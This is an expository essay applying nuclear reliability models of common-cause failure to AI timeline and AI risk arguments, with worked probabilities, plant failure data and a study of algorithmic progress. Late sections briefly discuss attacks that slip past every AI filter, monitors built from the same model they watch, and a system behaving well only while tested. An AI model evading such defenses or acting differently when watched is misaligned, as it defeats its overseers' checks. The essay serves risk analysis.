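# Shared causes of failure in AI timeline and AI risk arguments

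## What does it mean for routes or defenses to be independent?

A common-cause failure is the failure of two or more things through one shared cause. Two backup pumps on the same power line both stop when the line goes down, so the second pump adds less safety than its own reliability record suggests. Reliability engineers in the nuclear, space and process industries have long studied these failures. The same problem arises in arguments about advanced AI, meaning systems that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Timeline arguments are about when advanced AI will arrive, and risk arguments are about whether it will cause a catastrophe. Both often list several routes to an outcome or several defenses against it. For example, advanced AI could come from larger training runs or from better methods, and a catastrophe could come from misuse or from a system with harmful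 goals, while several safety measures could prevent it. How strongly such a list supports a conclusion depends on whether the items on it can fail for the same reason.

A route is one way an outcome could come about. A defense is a measure that should prevent a harm even if the other measures fail. In a disjunctive argument, an outcome is likely because any one of several routes would produce it, while in a conjunctive argument, an outcome is unlikely because several conditions must all be true. The EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* has an AI example of each. Joseph Carlsmith treats existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI as the joint result of six conditions, while Nate Soares lists conditions any one of which would be enough. The two forms can also describe the same risk at different scales. The essay *ai doom is not only disjunctive* treats the risk from any single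 AI project as conjunctive and fairly low, and the risk from all projects over time as disjunctive and higher.

### The two formulas

The conditional probability P(B | A) is the probability of B once one knows that A happened. A and B are independent if P(B | A) = P(B), so that learning that one route failed leaves the odds on the other where they were. The probability that several things all happen is always a chain of conditional probabilities:

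P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

Independence lets one drop the conditions and simply multiply. For routes that succeed with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, and for defenses that fail with probabilities q₁, q₂, …, qₙ, this gives:

P(at least one route succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

P(all defenses fail) = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Suppose three routes to advanced AI each have a 30% chance of success over some period. If they are independent, all three fail with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34.3%, so at least one succeeds with probability 65.7%, even though each is unlikely to succeed alone. But if the three routes are really the same route, such as three companies using one recipe that works for all of them or for none, the probability that at least one succeeds is 30%, the same as for a single company.

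### A prerequisite that every route needs

Most real cases probably lie between those two. Suppose all three routes need the same prerequisite, such as a steady supply of advanced chips, which has a 60% chance of being available. If it is available, each route has a 50% chance of succeeding, independently of the others. Each route still has a 30% chance overall (0.6 × 0.5), so studying the routes one at a time gives the same numbers as before. But the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.6 × (1 − 0.5³) = 52.5%.

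The 13-point difference arises because each failure lowers the next route's chance of success. The first route fails 70% of the time. Its failure is some evidence that the chips never came, so the chance that the prerequisite holds drops from 60% to 43%, and the second route's chance of success drops from 30% to 21%. If the second route also fails, the third route's chance drops to 14%. The probability that all three fail is therefore about 0.70 × 0.79 × 0.86, or 47.5%, compared with 34.3% if the routes were independent.

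Adding routes helps much less when they share a prerequisite. Ten independent routes at 30% each would give a total probability of 97.2%. Ten routes with the shared prerequisite give 59.9%, and adding more can't raise the total above 60%. After the first four or five routes, the total depends mostly on the estimate for the prerequisite, so the argument should focus on that estimate.

### Which way dependence pushes

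Marvin Rausand, a reliability engineer, gives the standard definition of positive dependence in his lecture slides *Common Cause Failures*. Two items have positive dependence when the failure of either makes the failure of the other more probable. The chance that both fail is then greater than the product of their separate chances.

A common cause is enough to produce this. Let C be a condition that raises the probability of both A and B, and suppose that A and B are independent of each other when C holds and also when it doesn't. A positive correlation between A and B then follows as a matter of mathematics, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* sets out. The size of the effect is easy to write down:

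P(A and B) − P(A)P(B) = P(C) × P(not C) × [P(A | C) − P(A | not C)] × [P(B | C) − P(B | not C)]

For two of the routes above, both succeed 15% of the time, against 9% under independence, a gap of 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6 percentage points. The gap is largest when the condition has about a 50% chance of holding and makes a big difference to each route's chance of success. A prerequisite that is nearly certain to hold adds little error to the independent calculation, even if every route needs it.

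Positive dependence makes successes more likely to occur together, and failures too. Its effect on an argument depends on the argument's form. If three routes each keep a 30% chance of success, dependence lowers the chance that at least one succeeds, because more of the successes occur in cases where another route also succeeds and only one is needed. If the three 30% items are instead steps of a conjunctive argument, dependence raises the chance that all of them hold, from 2.7% to 7.5% in the prerequisite example. It also raises the chance that every defense fails. If three defenses each fail 10% of the time and are independent, all three fail 0.1% of the time. But suppose they fail only in a difficult situation that arises 20% of the time, and that each then fails half the time, independently of the others. Each defense still fails 10% of the time overall, but all three fail together 2.5%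 of the time, which is 25 times as often.

| How the three items are related | At least one route succeeds (30% each) | All steps hold (30% each) | All defenses fail (10% each) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 65.7% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| One shared condition, as above | 52.5% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Identical | 30% | 30% | 10% |

A false assumption of independence can bias estimates of AI risk in either direction. People who infer danger from a long list of routes to disaster will overstate the danger, and people who infer safety from a long list of steps that a disaster would require, or from many layers of defense, will understate it.

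These comparisons keep each item's own probability fixed, but discovering a shared prerequisite often changes those probabilities too. A forecaster who gave each route 50% without considering chips should cut that to 30% before combining the routes. Also, checking every pair for independence is not enough when there are three or more items. If three defenses each fail half the time, any two could fail together a quarter of the time, as independence requires, while all three still fail together a quarter of the time instead of an eighth.

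An estimate can avoid assuming independence by multiplying the probabilities that each layer of protection fails given that the earlier ones have failed. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne) does this for four layers of protection against extinction or something close to it: scientific barriers, a ban on research, AI with harmless goals (alignment), and the ability to detect and disable dangerous systems (oversight). If each probability is 50%, the chance that all four layers fail is 6.25%. This calculation is valid however the layers depend on each other, but it is easy to supply unconditional probabilities by mistake. A reply, *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025), points out that some methods of oversight rely on aligned AI and are useless once alignment has failed. If half of the methods are like this, oversight's chance of working falls from 50% to 25%, and the chance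 that all four layers fail rises to 9.375%. That is an increase of half, though Grossi puts it at a third. The even split reflects ignorance about the methods rather than evidence, and Grossi concedes that the principle behind it is controversial.

### Limits that hold under any dependence

Sometimes nobody knows how the items are related. The separate probabilities still confine the answer to a range:

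largest pᵢ ≤ P(at least one succeeds) ≤ p₁ + … + pₙ (or 1, if the sum is greater)

q₁ + … + qₙ − (n − 1) (or 0, if that is negative) ≤ P(all fail) ≤ smallest qᵢ

For the three routes, the range runs from 30%, if the routes are identical, to 90%, if no two ever succeed together. For the three defenses, it runs from 0% to 10%.

Assuming independence gives 65.7% for the routes, which is around the middle of the possible range, so the true probability can't be lower by much more than a factor of two. For the defenses it gives 0.1%, which is almost at the bottom of the range, and the true probability could be a hundred times higher. With six such defenses, multiplication gives one in a million, but the upper limit is still 10%. An unjustified assumption of independence therefore does the most damage when someone multiplies small failure probabilities to get a tiny one.

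A tiny calculated probability is also suspect when the chance of a flaw in the argument behind it is far larger, as *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues for catastrophic risks in general. The assumption of independence could be such a flaw. If there is a 2% chance that the six defenses share a weakness that makes them all fail together 10% of the time, that possibility alone adds 0.2% to the probability that they all fail, which is two thousand times the original one in a million. The estimates for the individual defenses then have almost no effect on the total.

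### Where dependence comes from

The simplest source of dependence is a shared cause in the world, such as the chip supply, which can link routes or defenses that don't influence each other at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two commuters, strangers to each other, who both tend to skip the 8 a.m. train when it is full and when it has no diner car. Their choices are correlated, and remain so even once we know whether the train is full, because the diner car still affects both. Similarly, if routes depend on both chips and money, a forecast that accounts for chips and then treats the routes as independent misses the correlation that comes from money.

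Dependence can also come from a shared unknown in the forecaster's mind. Suppose that the chip supply is secure but nobody knows how hard advanced AI is to build. Each route's chance of success is either 50% or 10%, and the forecaster considers the two figures equally likely, so each route again averages 30%. The routes have no physical connection, and whichever figure is right, the failure of one doesn't affect the next. Yet the chance that at least one of the three succeeds is the average of 87.5% and 27.1%, or 57.3%, and one failure should lower the forecaster's estimate for the next route from 30% to 24%.

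Nuclear engineers call this the state-of-knowledge correlation. According to the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, it arises when analysts use the same data to estimate the failure rates of several similar components, so that an error in the data affects every estimate. Analysts who ignore the correlation underestimate the average risk, because for two components with the same uncertain failure probability q, the average of q² exceeds the square of q's average by the variance of q. For the three defenses, being unsure whether all three fail 1% or 19% of the time raises the chance that they all fail together from 0.1% to 0.34%.

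In power plant studies, the correction has often been very small. Choi (2017), in *How to Treat SOKC Effects in PSA Quantification*, gives two reasons: many different kinds of event contribute to the risk of reactor core damage, and plants have their own data, so they rely less on a common pool. Neither reason seems to apply to forecasts about advanced AI, because the lists of routes are short and no route has a track record of producing it. Choi also distinguishes correlated data from common-cause failure. This distinction matters in practice because better information can remove a shared unknown, but removing a shared cause requires changing the system.

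A third kind of dependence is the cascade, in which one failure triggers another. Rausand describes cascades in which a failed item shifts its load to its neighbors, which then fail too. Among AI defenses, an automatic filter that stops working might send human reviewers more cases than they can read. Because the filter fails first, making it more reliable also protects the reviewers. When defenses share a cause of failure instead, strengthening one does not protect the others from that cause. An attempted defense can also weaken another. Grossi imagines a push to ban AI research that dries up funding, fails to stop powerful AI, and leaves oversight methods out of date when that AI arrives.

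Dependence can also be negative, meaning that one failure makes another less likely. In Rausand's example, two machines heat or shake each other, so while one is down for repair, the other is less likely to break. Routes to advanced AI may behave like this when they compete for the same researchers and money. If the failure of one of the 30% routes frees enough resources to raise another's chance of success from 30% to 40%, the chance that at least one of the two succeeds is 58% (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4), compared with 51% if they were independent.

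Rausand considers positive dependence the more relevant kind in most reliability work. This may not carry over to AI routes, since a company can move staff and chips from a disappointing approach to one that works. But moving them helps only if the cause of the failure was specific to the first route. If the first approach failed because the chips never arrived, researchers who move to another approach will have no chips for their experiments there either.

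## How do engineers measure failures that share a cause?

Nuclear engineers began to quantify shared failures in the 1970s, when they had to estimate the risk of accidents that had never happened. A reactor has duplicates of most important safety equipment, so the estimate depends heavily on how often the duplicates fail together. *Common Cause Failure Modeling*, by Stott, Britton and colleagues, traces the main tool to the missile industry. In 1961 Bell Laboratories developed the fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of part failures that would make a whole system fail, for the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 applied such methods to US nuclear plants and included "common mode" failures, but the rates it used for them had little basis. Joel Yellin of the Rand Corporation called the validity of the procedure "extremely weak".

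Engineers soon developed better methods. Karl Fleming introduced the beta factor in 1975, William Vesely adapted a model of random shocks in 1977, and by 1985 Ali Mosleh and others had developed the multiple Greek letter and alpha factor models. The NRC and the power industry's research institute described these methods in joint guidelines in 1988, and the NRC updated the guidelines in 1998.

Duplicates failed together in the 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant. On March 11 an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and its emergency diesel generators started as intended. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded most of the generators or the switchgear that carried their power. Reactors 1 to 4 lost all AC power, and three reactor cores melted. One generator at reactor 6 kept working because it stood on higher ground and was cooled by air, so it didn't need the seawater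 pumps that the tsunami had wrecked.

### Root causes and coupling factors

A root cause is the reason an item failed. Rausand defines a coupling factor as a property that makes several items susceptible to the same root cause. At Fukushima the root cause was the flood, and the main coupling factor was the low position of the generators and switchgear. Rausand says that looking for coupling factors is the same as looking for similarities. Typical ones are a shared design, software, maintenance staff, procedures or location.

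One root cause can affect duplicate components in more than one way. Ma, Knudsen and colleagues (2021), in *Feasibility Study of Developing Alternative Common-Cause Failure Model for Event Assessment*, sorted 434 shared-cause events from US nuclear plants into 16 causes and 11 coupling factors, the links through which a cause affects several components. Most causes had several coupling factors. For instance, a maintenance error might spread to a second pump because the same crew services both, or because two crews follow the same faulty manual. Hiring a second crew would remove only the first of these links.

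Failures that share a cause don't have to happen at the same moment. In Rausand's example, humidity in a production room makes every gas detector there more likely to fail, but the failures may be far apart in time. The danger is that a second detector fails before anyone has repaired the first.

Engineers put the shared causes they can name into the fault tree as separate events. For example, two pressure sensors might both miss a dangerous rise in pressure because solids have plugged the connection they share, or because someone has miscalibrated both. Other shared causes are too numerous or too poorly understood to list, so engineers account for them with a few parameters. The standard models assume that the duplicate components are identical, with the same total failure probability q, and that any two are as likely to fail together as any other two.

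### The beta factor

The beta factor model allows only two kinds of failure: a component fails alone, or it fails along with all of its duplicates. The parameter β is the share of a component's failure probability that comes from the second kind. For n duplicates:

P(all n fail) = βq + [(1 − β)q]ⁿ

The first term is the probability of a shared failure, and the second is the probability that n separate failures coincide. If three defenses each fail 10% of the time and β = 0.1, the shared part is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Each defense also fails separately 9% of the time, and the probability that all three do so at once is 0.09³ ≈ 0.07%. In total, all three fail 1.07% of the time, compared with 0.1% if their failures were independent.

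Adding defenses soon makes little difference. With a beta of 10%, two defenses fail together 1.81% of the time, three 1.07%, four 1.01% and ten 1.00%. If the ten defenses were independent, they would fail together one time in ten billion, so the shared cause makes joint failure a hundred million times more likely. With three or more defenses, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared-cause term, βq.

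That term shrinks only if the shared causes are reduced. Suppose better engineering halves the separate failures, from 9% to 4.5%, and leaves the shared ones at 1%. Each defense now fails 5.5% of the time instead of 10%, but three of them still fail together 1.01% of the time. The beta factor has risen from 10% to 18%. Because beta is a ratio, a high value can mean that the engineers have already removed most of the other causes.

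The model is appealing because it needs only one number besides the failure probability. However, it assumes that a shared cause always disables every duplicate, so it overstates the joint risk if many shared causes disable only some of them.

### The multiple Greek letter model

The multiple Greek letter model adds a parameter for each further component that a cause might reach. Here β is the share of a component's failure probability that comes from causes that also disable at least one duplicate. The next letter, γ, is the share of β's part that comes from causes that disable at least two duplicates, and δ does the same for three. If Qₖ is the probability that a cause disables a particular set of k components and no others, then for three components:

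Q₁ = (1 − β)q

Q₂ = ½ × β(1 − γ)q

Q₃ = βγq

The ½ appears because a component that fails in a pair has two possible partners. All three can fail through three separate causes, through one cause that disables a pair and another that disables the third, or through a single cause. Torabi and Čepin, in *An extension to the Alpha Factor method*, give the sum:

P(all three fail) = Q₁³ + 3Q₁Q₂ + Q₃

If β stays at 0.1 for the three defenses and γ is 0.5, half of the shared part comes from causes that disable all three. Then Q₁ = 9%, Q₂ = 0.25% and Q₃ = 0.5%. The three terms are 0.07%, 0.07% and 0.5%, which add up to 0.64%. Setting γ to 1 gives 1.07%, the same as the beta factor model. If γ is 0, no single cause disables all three, and the total is 0.21%, still about twice the figure under independence.

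A group of m components needs m − 1 letters, and there is seldom enough data to estimate them for large groups. For ten defenses, someone would have to supply seven more values after β and γ. If all seven are 1, a single cause disables all ten defenses 0.5% of the time. If all seven are 0.5, the figure is 0.004%. Someone who has observed only three defenses can't tell which case applies.

### The alpha factor

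The alpha factor model starts from counts of events. The alpha factor αₖ is the fraction of failure events in which exactly k components fail, so with nₖ such events on record, the estimate is:

αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)

Suppose operators test the three defenses together 4,000 times. They record 1,080 events in which a cause disabled one defense, 30 in which it disabled two and 20 in which it disabled all three. That makes 1,130 events, with α₁ = 95.6%, α₂ = 2.7% and α₃ = 1.8%. If the operators test all components at the same time, as here, the probabilities follow from:

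Qₖ = k × αₖ × q / [C(m − 1, k − 1) × αₜ]

Here αₜ = α₁ + 2α₂ + … + mαₘ, and C(m − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to choose which other components fail.

This record describes the same defenses as the Greek letter example. Counting each failed defense separately gives 1,080 + 60 + 60 = 1,200 failures in 12,000 individual tests, or 10%. Of the 1,200 failures, 120 had a shared cause, so β = 10%, and 60 of those 120 came from events that disabled all three defenses, so γ = 50%. If we count events instead, only 50 of 1,130, or 4.4%, had a shared cause. Published figures are therefore hard to compare without knowing whether each one counts events or failed components.

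In *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimations*, Marshall, Rasmuson and Mosleh (1998) preferred alpha factors to Greek letter parameters because alpha factors have a firmer statistical basis and allow defensible ranges of uncertainty. Engineers can also estimate alpha factors without knowing the number of tests, which plants often leave out of the failure database.

Analysts need to know why defenses failed, because two can fail in the same test for unrelated reasons. Exactly two would do so in about 90 of the 4,000 tests, three times the number of pairs that one cause disabled. Nuclear equipment is reliable enough that such coincidences are rare. A double failure there is therefore strong evidence of a shared cause, but it is weak evidence when defenses fail 10% of the time.

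### The shock model

The binomial failure rate model treats shared causes as shocks that strike the whole group at random. Each component fails in a shock with probability p, independently of the others, and components also fail separately between shocks. Its original form uses rates per unit of time. For a single period with shock probability s and separate failure probability r:

P(all n fail) = s × [1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)]ⁿ + (1 − s) × rⁿ

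The previous section's example, in which each defense failed half the time in a difficult situation, used this model with s = 20%, p = 50% and r = 0. The model matches the beta factor example more closely if shocks cause a tenth of each defense's 10% failure probability. This happens when s = 2%, p = 50% and r = 9.1%, and all three defenses then fail together 0.40% of the time.

The shock model needs three parameters no matter how large the group is. One is hard to estimate because a shock that disables nothing leaves no record, as Stott and colleagues point out.

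With p = 1, every shock disables everything and the model turns into the beta factor model. For lower values of p, the joint probability keeps falling as the group grows, so the choice of model matters much more for ten defenses than for three. In every row of this table except the first, shared causes account for a tenth of each defense's failures:

| Model (each defense fails 10% of the time) | All three fail | All ten fail |
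| --- | --- | --- |
| Independence | 0.1% | 0.00000001% |
| Shock, each defense fails half the time in one | 0.40% | 0.005% |
| Multiple Greek letter, γ = 0.5 | 0.64% | needs seven more parameters |
| Shock, each defense fails 90% of the time in one | 0.91% | 0.43% |
| Beta factor | 1.07% | 1.00% |

Estimates from the models that include shared causes differ by less than a factor of three for three defenses and by a factor of more than 200 for ten. Anyone assessing a long list of defenses therefore needs evidence on whether a shared cause stops all of them or only makes each one less likely to work.

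### Measured values

The US records are large by the standards of the subject. For 1980 to 1995, Marshall and colleagues had more than 1,200 shared-cause events and about 12,000 independent failures to work with. Their beta factors include:

| Equipment | Beta factor |
| --- | --- |
| Batteries | 1.0–1.3% |
| Motor-operated valves | 1.5–5.7% |
| Emergency diesel generators | 3.1–5.1% |
| Pumps | 0.6–9.8% |

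The diesel generators' γ ranged from 0.42 to 0.63, depending on group size and whether the generators failed to start or failed while running, so the worked example's 0.5 is realistic. Across types of equipment, α₂ averaged 4.25%, and 90% of the fitted distribution was between 0.8% and 9.8%.

Industrial standards use a similar range. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, includes a checklist on which engineers score, among other things, how well they have separated the duplicates and how much the designs differ. The score leads to a beta factor between 0.5% and 5% for logic units, or between 1% and 10% for sensors and for devices that act on the signal, such as valves. The 10% in the worked example is at the top of the usual range.

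Maintenance and design problems were major contributors to the events in the US database, and many of the design problems came from later modifications. Human errors in following procedures caused only a small share of the events, but these were more likely to disable all the redundant components. At one plant, for example, staff drained the fuel tanks of all the emergency diesel generators at the same time for a chemistry test.

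Staff found the vast majority of shared-cause events through tests and inspections, before the equipment was needed in an emergency. Typically they found a defect in one component, checked its duplicate and found the same defect there. This is good for safety, but it means the records contain little about conditions that arise only in a severe accident.

### From operating records to an estimate

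The analyst first has to decide what counts as a shared-cause event. Marshall and colleagues counted an event only if at least two components failed or deteriorated, close enough in time to threaten the system's task, because of one cause and one coupling mechanism. Written reports are often ambiguous, so two analysts reviewed each event, followed by a risk analyst and an outside expert.

Many events are only partial failures, so engineers count each as a fraction of one. *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates* (Degonish, 2026) lists a 2008 case in which poor maintenance disabled one of five diesel generators and slightly degraded the other four. The analysts gave each of the four a degradation value of 0.1. When rescaled to a group of two generators, the case counted as 0.046 of a double failure.

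Next, the analyst combines the counts with a prior, an initial estimate from broader data. For pairs of components, the prior puts α₂ at about 2% and carries as much weight as 23 observed failure events, 0.469 of them double failures. For generators that failed to start, the records Degonish used had one double failure and about 145 single ones. Those records alone would put α₂ at 0.68%. Combining them with the prior gives (0.469 + 1) / (22.9 + 146.4) = 0.87%. One more double failure would have raised this estimate by more than half.

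The estimate also depends on how the plant tests its equipment. Many plants stagger the tests, checking one generator at a time and testing the others only if it fails. Staff can then discover a fault that affects both generators of a pair by testing either one, but they can discover a fault in a single generator only by testing that generator. Records from staggered tests therefore contain a higher proportion of shared failures than records from simultaneous tests would. Degonish's estimate of α₂ for failure to start ranged from 0.57% to 1.45%, depending on the assumptions about testing.

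A generator fails to start about 0.22% of the time, so two generators that failed independently would both fail about five times in a million. Degonish's figures for shared failures, though small, raise this to between 17 and 37 times in a million, or roughly four to seven times as often.

In *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count 164 shared failures in the database for 1997–2001, about 33 a year, and 13 for 2017–2020, about three a year. They call the shortage of events one of the biggest problems for future estimates, because the prior increasingly determines the result.

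### Different causes and different components

A single average hides large differences between causes. Idaho National Laboratory, which keeps the database for the NRC, has therefore calculated separate alpha factors for five groups of causes. For electric pumps that fail to start, Ma and colleagues report an overall α₂ of 1.07%, but 3.47% for failures with an environmental cause, such as debris or extreme temperatures. Investigators who know why one pump failed can use the figure for that cause to judge how likely the other is to have failed too. But dividing a small number of events among five groups leaves even fewer for each estimate.

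A component can belong to more than one group of duplicates. A pump, for example, may share its design with one neighbor and its location with another. Engineers usually assume that each component belongs to only one group. Torabi and Čepin extend the alpha factor model so that a component can belong to several, each with its own shared causes.

Ma and colleagues' 2021 study reviewed the general dependency model, which can be used for components that aren't identical. The model describes each cause with three numbers: how often the harmful condition arises at a component, how likely the component is to fail when that happens (its fragility, which can differ between components), and how likely the condition is to reach the other components too (the coupling strength).

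Suppose a condition arises 20% of the time, and that one defense fails in half of those cases and a second in a tenth of them. Overall, the first fails 10% of the time and the second 2%. If the condition always arises separately for each defense, both fail 0.2% of the time, as they would if their failures were independent. If it always affects both at once, they fail together 1% of the time. With a coupling strength of one half, they fail together about 0.56% of the time. The separate failure rates are the same in all three cases, so engineers can distinguish the cases only with evidence about the coupling.

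The general dependency model fits AI defenses better than the older models do, because a filter and a human reviewer are not identical components. But it requires records of how often the condition arose without causing a failure, which failure reports rarely contain. Ma and colleagues judged it too complex and too demanding of data for practical use in the NRC's plant models. They recommended a version of the alpha factor model that separates the coupling factors but still assumes identical components.

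### What carries over to AI

The same method works for AI routes and defenses as well as for pumps. An analyst can name the visible shared causes, such as dependence on one chip supplier, and use a parameter to represent the rest. The earlier example of three routes to advanced AI that all need chips is a beta factor model. Each route has a 70% chance of failing, and missing chips account for 40 of those 70 percentage points, so the beta factor is 40/70, or about 57%.

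The simple beta formula needs a correction in such cases, because it assumes small probabilities. If two components are certain to fail and β = 0.1, it puts the chance that both fail at 0.1 + 0.9² = 91%. Torabi and Čepin ran into a similar oddity. Once a component's failure probability passed roughly 50%, their model with shared causes predicted fewer system failures than their model without them. They attribute this to shared causes becoming less important, but it looks like an effect of the same kind of approximation. A version that works for any q is:

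P(all n fail) = βq + (1 − βq) × [(1 − β)q / (1 − βq)]ⁿ

For the three routes, this gives 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5³ = 47.5%, the same as the direct calculation. Under the corrected formula, a given beta matters much less when failure is common. With β = 0.1, three defenses that each fail half the time fail together 15.1% of the time, against 12.5% under independence. If each fails once in a thousand times, they fail together about once in ten thousand times instead of once in a billion.

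The nuclear values don't carry over. Even spacecraft engineers have had trouble with them. Stott and colleagues caution that the generic values combine data from plants with different designs, maintenance and testing, and that the standard formulas for staggered tests give inconsistent results. Software has less in common with nuclear plants than spacecraft do, since spacecraft also have pumps and valves. Ma and colleagues say that the effects of one digital control system's failure on several others need explicit modeling instead of the usual parameters.

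Nobody has 16 years of reports on similar AI filters, monitors and training methods in which investigators traced each failure to its cause. But when an attack gets past one filter, AI developers can try it on all the others the same day, much as plant staff check the second pump after finding a fault in the first. Thousands of such trials would give usable alpha factors for the attacks tested, though not for a kind of attack nobody has thought of or for a system that behaves well only while people are testing it.

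AI systems also change quickly. The NRC's estimates use a rolling 15-year window of data, which assumes that diesel generators fail in much the same way today as they did a decade ago. An AI developer may replace a model within months. If the new model's monitor is built from that same model, the two can share a coupling factor that is absent from earlier records.

The third problem is that someone may be trying to make the defenses fail. Unlike a flood, an attacker can try many inputs and keep the ones that get past every defense. In the shock model, this raises both the number of shocks and the chance that each defense fails in a given shock. A beta factor estimated from ordinary use would then be too low, perhaps by a lot.

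The NRC warns that uncertainties in its models can also lead analysts to overestimate shared failures, and it wants better guidance on which components belong in the same group. Grouping all AI defenses together because they involve neural networks could be a similar mistake.

An analyst without data can still work out what a safety claim assumes. If three defenses each fail 10% of the time, a claim that they all fail together less than 0.2% of the time requires a beta factor of about 1% or lower. That is at the bottom of the IEC range for sensors, and most of the nuclear equipment in the table above had higher beta factors.

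## Do the routes to advanced AI all depend on more compute?

Nick Bostrom gave an early disjunctive argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He listed five paths to intellects far beyond the human level: AI, simulating a scanned human brain on a computer, biological enhancement, brain-computer interfaces, and better networks and organizations. He argued that having many paths should make us more confident of getting there eventually, because if one is closed, the others may still be open. The paths have different prerequisites. For example, a ban on gene editing wouldn't stop anyone from training AI. But Bostrom's argument is about whether superintelligence will ever arrive, and a timeline argument needs routes that can succeed within a given period. Biological enhancement would take decades to produce adult researchers, so it adds almost nothing to the chance of superintelligence by 2035.

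More recent lists cover only AI. Convergence Analysis, a research group, describes seven scenarios of rapid AI progress. Benjamin Todd, in *The case for AGI by 2030* (2025), names four drivers: larger base models, training models to reason, letting them think for longer before they answer, and scaffolding, the software that lets a model work through multi-step tasks. Todd says that growing compute and a growing research workforce underpin these drivers, and he doesn't present the four as independent. Larger models take more compute to train, training a model to reason adds to that, and longer thinking uses more compute for every question.

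These drivers are also hard to separate in the historical record. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a speed-up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models arrived. But in the same few months, developers also used more compute to run models and relied more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. The fourth measure, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, shows no speed-up.

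Ted Sanders and Ari Allyn-Feuer made the opposite, conjunctive argument in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). They listed ten steps on the way to AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less:

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps |
| --- | --- |
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
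| Industry builds cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Chip and power production grow massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

Sanders and Allyn-Feuer meant every step on their list to be necessary on any path, and they made each probability conditional on the earlier steps. Their 60% for inventing the algorithms therefore already includes competing ways to invent them. This answers the objection that the list neglects parallel paths only if no step can be bypassed. But AI might not need to learn faster than humans, for example, if developers can train one system slowly and then copy it a million times. Suppose each of the first five steps has a workaround with a 50% chance of working. If the workarounds are independent,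 the total rises from 0.4% to about 7%. If a single development, such as AI that takes over the engineering, provides all five, the total rises to 19%.

The estimate is now mostly of historical interest because it predates reasoning models, but it depends on compute as much as the disjunctive arguments do. Its steps on running costs and on chips and power have a joint probability of 7.4%. If both steps were certain, the overall estimate would be 5.4%.

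### Are better algorithms a separate route?

At first sight, better algorithms are a large and separate source of progress that could substitute for more compute if it runs short. Anson Ho and others estimated in 2024 that training a language model to a given level of performance took 22,000 times less compute in 2023 than in 2012.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where the improvement came from by recreating parts of this history on small models. They began with ablations, reverting one component at a time to an older version and measuring how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well. They tested the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule, and the parts of the network that handle word order, normalization and activation. Most of the changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor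 of two.

They then compared a modern Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with an LSTM, the older type it replaced after 2017. With all the studied improvements together, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute. Multiplying the separate gains had predicted a 21.7-fold reduction. Multiplying is valid only if each improvement saves the same proportion of compute whether or not the others are present, which is much like assuming independence. Perhaps some of the improvements fix the same weakness, so adding one leaves less for the others to fix.

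For methods that the team didn't test, published estimates give a factor of about 2 for mixture of experts (networks that activate only some of their parts for each word), 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into units. Multiplying by these factors brings the total to 76, which is smaller than 22,000 by a factor of 290.

The scaling experiments offer an explanation for most of the gap. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes and compared how their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell with more compute. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the curves to the compute budgets of 2017 gives a factor of 77. In contrast, a Transformer without the later improvements trailed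 the modern one by a roughly constant factor across sizes.

A second innovation whose value grows with scale is a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. Developers who followed the 2020 "Kaplan" rule used too little text. The 2022 "Chinchilla" rule corrected this. The two rules nearly agree for small models and diverge for large ones. Extrapolating to a typical 2023 budget gives this breakdown:

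| Source of the gain | Compute saved | Share of the total (on a log scale) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From LSTM to Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| From the Kaplan to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 times | 100% |

The two scale-dependent innovations account for 88% of total algorithmic progress. More compute alone would not have produced this progress, because someone had to invent the Transformer, but the invention helped so much because compute budgets kept growing. At the smallest budgets, the gain over the same period may have been only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give in ten years. Compute may also limit discovery. A method that only helps at large scale looks unimpressive in a small experiment, so researchers without much compute may discard it.

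How fast algorithmic progress appears also depends on the model used as the baseline. In one of the paper's examples, developers train ever larger mixture-of-experts models. Their efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by 63% a year, but relative to an ordinary Transformer it stays at a constant factor of two, so there is no progress after the first year. A forecaster who extrapolates the 63% and adds the growth in compute as a separate source of progress counts some of that compute twice.

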